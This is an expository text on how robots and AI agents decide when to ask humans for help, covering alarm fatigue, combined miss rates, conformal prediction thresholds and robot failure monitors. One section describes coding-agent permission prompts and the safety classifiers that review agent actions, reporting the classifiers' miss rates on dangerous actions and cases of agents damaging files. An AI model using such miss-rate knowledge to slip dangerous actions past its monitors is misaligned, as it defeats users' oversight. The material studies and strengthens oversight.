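Evidence from real workplaces is less consistent. A 2015 study in a children's hospital, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. On the general ward, 1% of the alarms needed action. The modelled response time was 7.7 minutes when a patient's monitor had raised fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The median response time did not follow this pattern and was lowest in the group with the most alarms. The delay came from the slowest responses, with the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rising from 18 minutes to 58. The study did not adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

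A larger study led by Christopher Bonafide followed 38 nurses and 100 children. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that only 50 of its 11,745 alarms needed action, or one in 235. Yet according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. Response time rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. Bonafide's team suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last few hours.

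Air traffic controllers showed no cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts about possible collisions, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the study found no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers were already following the traffic and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. By contrast, someone who supervises several robots may not know that a mug is sliding until the help request arrives.

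In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received one false warning were slower to move over for a later emergency vehicle, but two false warnings were no worse than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, however, cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. A designer therefore has to measure the strength of the effect with the people who will answer the requests, rather than rely on results from another setting.

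### The combined miss rate

A trap gets through if the detector misses it, or if the detector catches it and the human fails to act correctly in time. Let m be the detector's miss rate and h the chance that the human acts correctly on a real alarm. The combined miss rate is then

m + (1 − m)(1 − h).

If h falls as alarms multiply, a detector that catches more traps can make the whole system less safe. These figures are illustrative:

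| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's miss rate, m | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that the human acts correctly, h | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Combined miss rate | 43% | 19% |

The lower threshold cuts the detector's misses by two-thirds but more than doubles the number of traps that get through. With these figures, it would be safer than the higher threshold only if h stayed above 0.85. The formula assumes the human never notices a trap without a request, which is too pessimistic for somebody like an air traffic controller.

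The same calculation can express the lost attention in minutes. In the earlier example of 2,000 attempts, the lower threshold caught 95 falling mugs but raised 570 more false alarms. If those alarms reduced h from 0.95 to 0.60, the human would save about 33 fewer of the 95 mugs. At 5,000 minutes per mug, that adds about 290 minutes to each additional false alarm, compared with the five minutes needed to answer it.

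This also complicates the threshold H/(rM), where r is the chance that help averts the trap. Since r includes h, it depends on how often the agent calls, and so on the threshold itself. A designer therefore cannot calculate the threshold from a fixed r, but can measure h at several thresholds and compare the total expected loss at each. A laboratory could measure h by staging occasional falls with a cheap mug.

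*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies this reasoning to software agents whose riskier actions go to a human reviewer. In its model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and the safest policy does not escalate every action. The study models fatigue on a set of scored actions and does not observe real reviewers, so it is better evidence that escalating more actions eventually reduces safety than of the point at which this happens.

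### Permission prompts in coding agents

Many people who use coding agents now face this problem every day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before most commands and file changes. Each prompt is a help request, and the user approves or refuses the next action. Some of these actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can be final traps.

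Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, gives a later Anthropic figure of 97% and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't settle whether users are careless with commands either, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Estimating h would require knowing what share of dangerous actions users refuse.

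Other evidence suggests that prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, h was zero because the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of a real preference.

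Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is dangerous and goes beyond what the user authorised. Its fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested both on real actions by its own employees' agents:

| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses among 52 dangerous actions |
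|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions. Misses can only rise at this stage, because it receives only the actions that the first stage flagged.

How far misses rise is uncertain. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 dangerous actions, and the exact 95% interval runs from 8% to 30%. The interval for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, from about 0.3% to 0.5%, because the sample of ordinary actions is large. The first stage's 6.6% matches no whole number of cases out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%. The interval would run from about 1% to 16% with three misses and from about 2% to 19% with four. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it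 afterwards, so they leave out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how attentive the human would otherwise have been. If a person reviewed every action flagged by the first stage, they would have to refuse at least 89% of the dangerous ones to bring the combined miss rate below 17%. Assuming one action in 10,000 is dangerous, they would have to find one real danger in about 900 flags, compared with one in about 49 if both stages were used. A user who reviews every action without any classifier would have to refuse more than 83% of the dangerous ones to do better than auto mode. Anthropic similarly calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission prompts but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

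Auto mode also makes each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It calls the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, so a typical false alarm leads to one more attempt by the agent and takes no human time.

OpenAI has made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, by having a separate agent review its requests for approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer, which approves about 99% of the requests. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer refused seven of those actions, and Codex stopped to ask the user in three cases. If all seven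 refusals were correct and the reviewer missed nothing, a person answering all 720 prompts would have found about one in 103 worth refusing, close to the proportion in the arm's hypothetical case.

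## Guaranteeing a miss rate from a small set of recorded traps

A laboratory that wants to keep its miss rate at or below 5% may have only a few dozen recorded traps to use in choosing a threshold. Suppose it has recordings of 30 falling mugs and chooses a threshold that would have caught all 30. This is weak evidence that the long-run miss rate is below 5%, because a detector that misses 5% of falls still has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of catching 30 in a row.

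*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even with so few cases. It sets the threshold by ranking the recorded scores, which need not be probabilities. The designer needs no model of how falls happen. The method requires only that the recorded traps and the next trap be exchangeable.

### Exchangeability

Cases are *exchangeable* if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, so that every order is equally likely. If the 30 recorded falls and the arm's next fall are exchangeable, nobody shown all 31 without dates could pick out the newest one with better than a 1 in 31 chance.

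Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving. The recordings are short clips from different drives, and a warning system must judge several clips from one new drive. The new clips resemble one another, so they are not independent. Each new clip, taken alone, is still exchangeable with the recordings, so the guarantee holds for every clip, although misses may cluster.

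Thirty video frames of one falling mug do not count as 30 recorded falls, because the frames resemble each other far more than they will resemble the next fall. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing one trajectory at random from each recorded scene. Exchangeability also fails if the laboratory switches to taller mugs, or if the arm's policy changes so that it drops them in new ways.

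### From recorded scores to a threshold

Let n be the number of traps in the *calibration set*, the labelled examples that the designer holds back from training and uses only to choose the threshold. Let ε be the highest acceptable miss rate. The designer calculates

k = the whole part of ε(n + 1),

sorts the n trap scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. The agent asks for help at that score or above.

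The agent misses a new trap only if the trap scores below the threshold, which would put its score among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores (the n recorded ones and its own). Under exchangeability, the new trap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the chance of a miss is k/(n + 1), which is at most ε. Ties can only make misses rarer, because a score equal to the threshold triggers a request.

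With 30 recorded falls and a cap of 5%, ε(n + 1) is 1.55, so k is 1. If the lowest of the 30 scores is 0.04, the arm asks for help whenever a score is 0.04 or higher, and the chance of missing the next fall is at most 1/31, or 3.2%. With a cap of 10%, k is 3, the threshold rises to the third-lowest score, and the bound is 3/31, or 9.7%.

The "+ 1" matters in samples this small. A threshold at the second-lowest score would have missed one of the 30 recorded falls, or 3.3%, but the chance of missing the next fall would be 2/31, or 6.5%, which is above the 5% cap.

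The calculation uses no safe states. Statisticians call it *class-conditional* because it controls the error rate within one class, here the traps. Controlling the overall error rate would achieve little when only 5% of attempts end in a fall, because an arm that never asked for help would be right 95% of the time. Because the calculation leaves out safe states, the base rate can change without affecting the guarantee. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their data, which made no real difference to the results. Unlike the cost rule H/(rM), the method also works with uncalibrated scores. Halving every score would halve the conformal threshold and leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

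The calibration traps must not be in the detector's training data. A detector usually gives higher scores to traps it was trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too high for new ones.

### How few traps are too few

If ε(n + 1) is less than 1, k is 0 and there is no score to use as a threshold, so the agent must ask every time to keep the guarantee. The lowest cap that n recorded traps can support is therefore 1/(n + 1). A cap of 5% needs at least 19 traps, a cap of 1% needs 99, and a cap of 0.1% needs 999. If one attempt in 20 ends in a fall, recording 999 falls takes about 20,000 attempts.

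This limit applies to any rule that uses only the order of the scores. Luo and colleagues proved that if such a rule guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from n traps, its false-alarm rate must be at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. An arm with 30 recorded falls and a 0.1% cap on its miss rate would have to raise a false alarm on at least 96.9% of safe states. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds for all rules.

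The threshold also moves in steps. With a 5% cap, k stays at 1 from 19 to 38 traps, and the designer can use the second-lowest score only once there are 39. Increasing the number of traps from 19 to 38 tightens the bound from 5% to 2.6%, which is stricter than the designer asked for, without reducing false alarms.

Nobody can collect even 19 real examples of a final trap. A laboratory could drop vials of water or simulate the falls, but the guarantee would apply to real vials only if their falls were exchangeable with the substitutes. Someone would have to judge that from the physics and the handling, because it can't be checked from the ranking.

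### What the guarantee averages over

The 3.2% bound applies to the miss rate averaged over both which 30 falls the laboratory happened to record and which fall comes next. But the laboratory records its falls once and may then use the same threshold for months. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that any one fixed calibration set gives an error rate somewhat different from the average.

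If none of the 30 recorded falls is among the lowest-scoring 5% of all the falls the arm could have, the lowest recorded score lies above that whole group, and the arm will miss more than 5% of falls. The chance of that is again 0.95³⁰, or 21%. One laboratory in 20 would get a threshold that misses more than 9.5% of falls.

A laboratory that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold needs enough recorded falls to make that chance less than 5%. For a 5% cap and k = 1, it needs 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.9%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the last column:

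| Cap on the miss rate | Traps needed for the average guarantee | Traps needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimums apply to a threshold set at the lowest recorded score. Setting it at the second-lowest score requires 93 traps for a 5% cap and 95% confidence.

For any k, the miss rate across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k and mean k/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the corresponding theorem for independent draws from one distribution, so confidence in a single threshold requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to invert the Beta distribution to find the calibration size needed for a chosen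 confidence.

More recorded traps reduce the variation in the miss rate but do not by themselves keep it below the cap. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 recorded traps and a 5% cap, the standard deviation of the miss rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so most thresholds would miss between 3.6% and 6.4% of traps, and nearly half would miss more than 5%. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) calculated the chance of exceeding a 10% cap as 45% with 100 calibration cases and 48% with 500. With 100 recorded traps, using a stricter rank for the threshold, the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth, reduces that chance from 45% to 6%.

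Luo and colleagues argue that the stronger guarantee requires many more examples, a number proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a 5% cap with 95% confidence, this bound requires about 600 traps. The exact calculation requires 59, roughly three times the 19 needed for the average guarantee. The extra traps seem worth recording for a laboratory that will rely on one threshold for a long time and can record them safely.

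The average guarantee suits someone who will face very few traps. Luo and colleagues contrast a driver, who is unlikely to face more than one collision, with a company that runs a large fleet. The company also has to worry about many warnings failing together, which the average guarantee does not rule out.

Both versions of the guarantee also average over different kinds of trap. If 95% of falls are mugs sliding off the front edge and 5% are mugs tipping over at the back, an arm could miss all of the second kind and still meet a 5% cap. Similarly, Luo and colleagues note that drivers would want a warning system to meet its cap in wet weather as well as on average. A laboratory can set a separate threshold for each kind of fall if it can tell the kinds apart beforehand, but each threshold needs its own 19 recorded falls.

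### Tests with cars, grippers and quadcopters

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. An existing program predicted how nearby vehicles would move, and the system warned the driver if the predicted distance to another vehicle fell below a threshold. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, while the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. The results were similar on a second driving dataset with about 50 dangerous examples.

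They also checked whether misses came in clusters on the second dataset. With ε at 6%, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across the splits, and they take this as evidence that it stayed close to its target. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so an individual split could easily exceed 6%, though some of this spread comes from the small test sets. The result is reassuring about catastrophic clusters, but it does not show that any one calibration set would have kept the miss rate at or below 6%.

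Their other test used a neural network that estimates whether a robot gripper will pick up and carry an object successfully. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With ε at 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. At these rates, lowering ε from 10% to 5% in the earlier example of 2,000 attempts with 100 falls would catch five more falls and raise 133 more false alarms, or about 27 for each additional fall caught.

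Luo and colleagues then added increasing amounts of random noise to the gripper's score. The miss rate stayed within its bound every time, but false alarms increased, reaching a rate between 90% and 95% when the score was pure noise. A random score cannot separate failures from successes, so a threshold low enough to flag 95% of failures also flags about 95% of successes. The guarantee on misses therefore holds even for a poor detector, whose weakness shows up only as false alarms, so a certified miss rate is not evidence that the detector is good.

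Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to quadcopters in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches flights and stops any that look unsafe, and the state at that moment becomes a recorded trap. The system compares each new state with the nearest recorded unsafe state and the nearest safe one, and raises an alarm if the new state is close enough to the unsafe one.

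With only 25 recorded traps, holding some back for calibration leaves too few for training. Feldman and colleagues used all 25 for both by scoring each trap against the other 24 as if it were new, and they proved that the usual guarantee still holds for this kind of score. The standard classifiers they used for comparison needed separate data for each step, so they trained those on 15 unsafe flights and saved ten for calibration. The lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed with ten traps is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 1/26, or about 4%, with all 25.

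In a simulated room with obstacles, 52% of flights crashed when no warnings were given. With warnings based on 25 recorded crashes and a 20% cap on misses, none of 50 test flights crashed, whereas a 20% miss rate would have allowed about five crashes. The result probably beat the cap because the guarantee counts only an alarm in the final unsafe state, while the system could also raise one at any earlier step. In repeated tests of 500 flights each, misses stayed within the bound over a wide range of caps. The method produced fewer false alarms than most of the standard classifiers and about as many as the best one, a random forest that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe flights.

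Another test used camera images from a simulated quadcopter that had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 of them. The team tried several ways of compressing the images before comparing them, and the average miss rate stayed below the cap with every method. Simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the small dataset or a large pretrained image model.

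Feldman and colleagues also tested recordings that left out a kind of crash. They set a 5% cap on the miss rate and recorded crashes only from flights that started in one half of the room. Misses rose significantly as more test flights started in the other half. When the recordings included crashes from both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if the proportions changed. A laboratory with a limited budget for recording falls may therefore gain more from recording varied kinds than from matching the exact frequency of each.

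They choose the cap by dividing the share of all attempts that can acceptably end in an unsafe state without warning by the share that would become unsafe. If 5% of the arm's attempts would end in a fall and the laboratory can accept 0.1% ending in a fall without a request, the cap should be 2%, which requires at least 49 recorded falls. A safer arm could use a looser cap, but its falls would take longer to record.

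### Conformal risk control

A miss rate treats all misses as equally bad. Sweeping up an empty mug may take two minutes, while a full cup of coffee over the electronics may take an hour. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from error rates to the expected value of a loss that the designer chooses. The designer sets a limit α on the expected loss and selects the least cautious setting for which

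(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here B is the largest possible loss from a single case. The formula amounts to adding one imaginary case with loss B to the records and requiring the average loss to stay within the limit.

Suppose the laboratory has recorded 99 falls and wants to waste at most two minutes per fall on average, and no fall can waste more than 60 minutes. The 99 recorded falls and the imaginary one may together waste 200 minutes. Counting the imaginary fall at the full 60 leaves 140 for the recorded ones. The threshold is therefore the highest one at which the missed falls in the records would have wasted no more than 140 minutes in total. If every miss has a loss of 1 and α is ε, the calculation allows k − 1 recorded misses, which gives the same threshold as before.

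The proof extends the ranking argument. If the designer knew the new fall's loss at every setting, they could choose the least cautious setting that kept the average loss over all n + 1 falls within α. Since the new fall is equally likely to be any of these, its expected loss at that setting would be at most α. The designer doesn't know the new loss, so the formula uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place, which gives a setting at least as cautious. As long as more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss stays within α.

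In one test, a program marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of each polyp it missed. The researchers set the limit at 10% and calibrated the program on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The larger B is, the more recorded falls the method needs. If a fall could waste 5,000 minutes and the limit were still two minutes per fall, the laboratory would need at least 2,499 recorded falls, even if the arm missed none of them. If nobody can put an upper bound on the loss, as with an irreplaceable vial, the formula gives no threshold.

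The condition that caution must never increase the loss rules out some natural choices. A laboratory might want to limit all wasted time, counting five minutes for every request. Lowering the threshold then reduces the time lost to falls but adds time spent on requests, so the total can rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the loss can rise with caution, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however low the limit. Replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but this helps only if the loss almost never rises. For total wasted time, the most cautious setting is to ask at every decision, so the adjusted loss would never fall below the five minutes of a request, and the laboratory could not certify a limit lower than that.

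Human fatigue can also violate the condition, because the extra false alarms from a lower threshold can tire people and raise the combined miss rate of the detector and the human. Conformal methods can certify how often the detector misses a trap, but certifying the combined rate would require recordings of how people respond at each threshold.

Like the basic conformal guarantee, conformal risk control limits the average loss across possible calibration sets. Other methods limit the expected loss for the particular calibration set in use, with a confidence that the designer chooses. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two approaches and found the high-confidence methods much more conservative. With 100 times as much data, the gap between the limit and the actual risk shrinks about a hundredfold under conformal risk control but only about tenfold under the high-confidence methods. One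 of these, Learn then Test, can also handle losses that rise as the system becomes more cautious, though it needs a more complicated correction for testing many settings. The high-confidence methods' extra caution is easier to justify when one threshold will be used for a long time to catch serious traps.

### The same guarantee with very different numbers of requests

Two detectors with the same certified miss rate can require very different amounts of human work. Zwart studied this with classifiers that keep every label they cannot confidently rule out. If both labels remain, a person or a further test must decide between them. The classifiers predicted the results of laboratory toxicity tests on chemicals. For each test, Zwart required an error rate of at most 10% within each class, with 90% confidence.

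The classifier left 23% of chemicals undecided on one test and 84% on another. Differences in ranking ability do not seem to explain this gap, because the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85 on all twelve tests in the study. The gap is probably due in part to the number of toxic examples available for calibration, which was about 229 for the first test and only 77 for the second, so the second needed a stricter correction. The rest depends on how the scores of the two classes overlap near the thresholds, which neither the guarantee nor the AUROC describes.

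Settings for a single classifier can differ almost as much. In another of Zwart's examples, a classifier predicted whether chemicals dissolve in water. With one setting, it wrongly ruled out an estimated 3 soluble chemicals per 1,000 and left 785 undecided, while with another it wrongly ruled out 12 and left 514 undecided. The two settings had different error limits, and both were on the efficient frontier, meaning no other setting was better in every respect.

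Zwart recommends fixing the thresholds first, then counting outcomes on a separate set of labelled examples. For the arm, false alarms are easy to measure because safe attempts are plentiful, but measuring misses is harder because it requires new falls. The falls used for calibration cannot serve as a test because, if the threshold is set to their lowest score, the arm flags all of them by construction.

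### Asking when several actions seem right

Some robots use conformal prediction to detect ambiguity instead of traps. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that uses a language model to propose four possible next steps and adds the option "not listed here". It keeps every option whose score is above a conformal threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which.

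The guarantee covers whether the correct option is in the set. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of its tasks. Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 examples and used a stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% confidence. In an office kitchen, they aimed for 85% success. The robot asked for help in 67% of trials and had a correct plan in 87%, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

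The language model's quality affected how many questions the system asked more than how often it succeeded, just as the gripper's score affected false alarms more than misses. With GPT-3.5, an older model that was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still chose correct plans in 87% of cases but needed help in 86%.

A guarantee on completed tasks doesn't limit the miss rate for traps, because the 15% of tasks that may fail could include every case in which the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave. If the model is confidently wrong, only the dangerous option remains, so the robot does not ask. It may also ask a person to choose between two harmless places for a sponge. Limiting the miss rate for traps would require a separate calibration on recorded traps.

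*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses correct plans that the robot cannot carry out. The system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and includes "none of the above" among the options. If more than one option remains, the robot asks the user to clarify the task. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and uses the demonstration to improve its policy. The robot is guaranteed to choose correctly among acting, asking and handing over in at least a share 1 − ε of scenarios.

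## Setting thresholds over whole episodes, with time left to act

The basic conformal guarantee covers one decision about one new case. An arm that runs its detector at every step makes hundreds of decisions in each *episode*, or full attempt at the task. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps and its errors are independent. A safe episode of 500 steps then has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, chance of passing without an alarm, so the detector interrupts somebody in 99.3% of such episodes.

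Real errors are seldom independent, because consecutive camera images look much alike. As few as 1% of safe episodes raise a false alarm if the alarms all come from a few odd episodes, but every safe episode might raise one if the alarms are spread out. Both cases average five false alarms per episode, so a designer who knows only the per-step rate cannot tell them apart.

Repeated checks have the opposite effect on misses. If a mug slides for ten steps before it falls, the arm needs to detect the slide at only one of them. A detector that misses 20% of dangerous steps independently would miss all ten about once in ten million falls. A detector that cannot detect glass mugs would miss all ten every time a glass mug fell. Either way, the miss rate per fall is no higher than the miss rate per step, whereas the false-alarm rate per episode can be far higher than the false-alarm rate per step.

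Per-step calibration is still in use. *AEGIS* (2026), a monitor that decides when a robot should escalate, caps false triggers at 10% per step on runs that would not have failed. If errors were independent, ten such checks would interrupt 65% of those runs. Tightening the per-step cap is a clumsy remedy. In episodes of about 500 steps, keeping false alarms to 1% of safe episodes would require a rate of one in 50,000 steps if errors were independent, and that rate would be much stricter than necessary if they were not.

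### One score per episode

A better remedy is to calibrate the threshold on whole episodes. An episode raises an alarm exactly when its highest trap score passes the threshold, so the designer needs only that score from each episode. Suppose a laboratory has recorded 99 safe episodes. It sorts their highest scores and sets the threshold just above the 95th lowest. A new safe episode's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that the episode raises an alarm is at most 5%. Steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, because only whole episodes have to be exchangeable.

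The laboratory can cap misses in the same way by using recorded falls instead of safe attempts. The choice of recordings determines which error the guarantee covers:

| Recordings used for calibration | Where the threshold goes | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | Near the top of their highest scores | Safe episodes with a false alarm | Misses |
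| Failed episodes | Near the bottom of their highest scores | Failures with no request | False alarms |

A laboratory with both kinds of recording can calculate both thresholds. Suppose that keeping false alarms to at most 5% requires a threshold of at least 0.6, and keeping misses to at most 5% requires a threshold of at most 0.3. No single threshold meets both caps, so the laboratory needs a better detector or a looser cap. If the false-alarm cap instead requires at least 0.3 and the miss cap at most 0.6, any threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 meets both.

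One fixed threshold can suit a task badly because scores rise and fall during a normal episode. An arm may be much less certain while closing its gripper on a mug than while crossing an empty part of the table. A threshold high enough to allow for every normal grasp would fail to flag an equally high score over the empty table, where it would signal trouble. Many monitors therefore use a *time-varying band*, the average score of successful episodes at each moment plus a margin. To make the guarantee hold for the whole episode, the designer bases the margin on each recording's largest deviation from the average, which again reduces an episode to one number. The band assumes that episodes run to a similar schedule, since an arm that starts late reaches its normal peak when the band is low.

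### INSIGHT: learned triggers and conformal thresholds

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compares several ways of deciding when a robot should ask for help, and its results show that a per-step threshold can perform badly over whole episodes. The robot arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm made 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot. Each attempt had about 15 steps, and an annotator marked every step at which the chosen movement did nothing to advance the task.

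Karli and colleagues set conformal thresholds on the *entropy* of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible outputs. They capped the share of steps that needed help but weren't flagged at 20%. They also trained a small network to request help based on a sequence of several uncertainty measures. The conformal threshold caught 82% of the steps that needed help, and the network caught 78%. But only 32% of the conformal requests came at steps that needed help, compared with 80% of the network's. These averages imply that the conformal threshold also flagged about 64% of the steps that needed no help, and the network about 7%.

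Over whole episodes, the same per-step threshold flagged every attempt, including all the successful ones. The researchers also tried setting the threshold on the highest entropy in each episode, and training the network only on whether each episode succeeded:

| Request rule | Failed episodes with a request | Successful episodes with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold set on single steps | 100% | 100% |
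| Conformal threshold set on each episode's highest score | 77% | about 30% |
| Network trained on labelled steps | 96% | about 42% |
| Network trained on episode outcomes | 73% | about 11% |

The right-hand column is approximate because it is calculated from the average precision, recall and accuracy that Karli and colleagues report. Calibrating on the episode's highest score removed most of the needless requests. Its miss rate was 23%, slightly above the 20% target, but with only about 70 failed episodes in all, a gap that small could easily be chance.

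In failed episodes, the network trained on labelled steps also requested help earliest. Its first request came at step 5.6 on average, compared with 6.9 for the episode-level conformal threshold and 7.9 for the network trained on outcomes.

The experiment changed both the score and the method of setting the threshold, so it does not show that learned triggers make conformal calibration unnecessary. The conformal rules used plain entropy or a similar measure, while the network had a better score. A conformal threshold can only pick a point on the ROC curve of the score it is applied to. A designer could set a conformal threshold on the trained network's output and cap misses with far fewer false alarms, but Karli and colleagues did not test that combination.

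The missing cap mattered when the researchers moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones. The trained network then caught only 43% of the steps that needed help, down from 78%. The conformal threshold on entropy still caught 75%, but it also flagged about 69% of the steps that needed no help.

### Monitors calibrated only on successful episodes

Most robot monitors of this kind are calibrated only on successful episodes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which introduced the FIPER monitor, takes this approach because producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because a robot can fail in too many ways to record them all. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) took the same approach earlier, and *Foresight* (2026) did so later.

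The thresholds in these systems limit false alarms but not misses. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), for instance, uses such a band to stop failing attempts before they damage the robot or its surroundings. With a 5% setting, the band stops at most 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, but it could let any number of damaging ones continue.

Calibrating a threshold to limit false alarms does not limit missed failures. If a detector's score were pure noise, a threshold calibrated to flag 5% of successful episodes would also flag about 5% of failed ones and miss the other 95%. Luo and colleagues capped misses instead, so noise in their gripper score led to more false alarms.

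FIPER's way of limiting false alarms can make it miss more failures. It computes one score for how unfamiliar the camera images are and another for how uncertain the robot's planned actions are, and sums each over a short window. It raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their bands. False alarms therefore cannot be more frequent than with either score alone, so the cap still holds. But FIPER misses a failure if either score stays within its band. If each score alone missed 20% of failures, the pair would miss between 20% and 40%.

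*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Ward and colleagues trained a model on successful episodes to predict what the cameras and joint sensors would show next, and used its uncertainty as the score. They smooth the score over 50 time steps, take the highest value in each episode and calibrate on those values. Smoothing prevents a brief flicker in the score from setting off an alarm, but it slows the response to real trouble. They report a failure detection rate 3.8% higher than that of the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. This rate was measured on particular failures and is not guaranteed, because the calibration guarantee covers only successful episodes.

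Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) also use a time-varying band in *Robot-WATCHDOG*. Their monitor tracks the objects in a scene and compares their paths and relative movements with those in successful demonstrations. This helps with errors such as picking up the wrong object, where the robot's own movement looks normal. The researchers acknowledge that their cap on false alarms is only approximate, because they use the plain quantile of the calibration scores without the small-sample correction (the "+ 1" in the conformal formula).

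They summarise both kinds of error with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. With calibrated thresholds, their better version scored 0.68 on a public set of tasks and 0.64 on their own set, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest rival method. It would have scored 0.75 and 0.72 with the best possible thresholds, chosen in hindsight, so calibrating without any examples of failure lowered the score only slightly.

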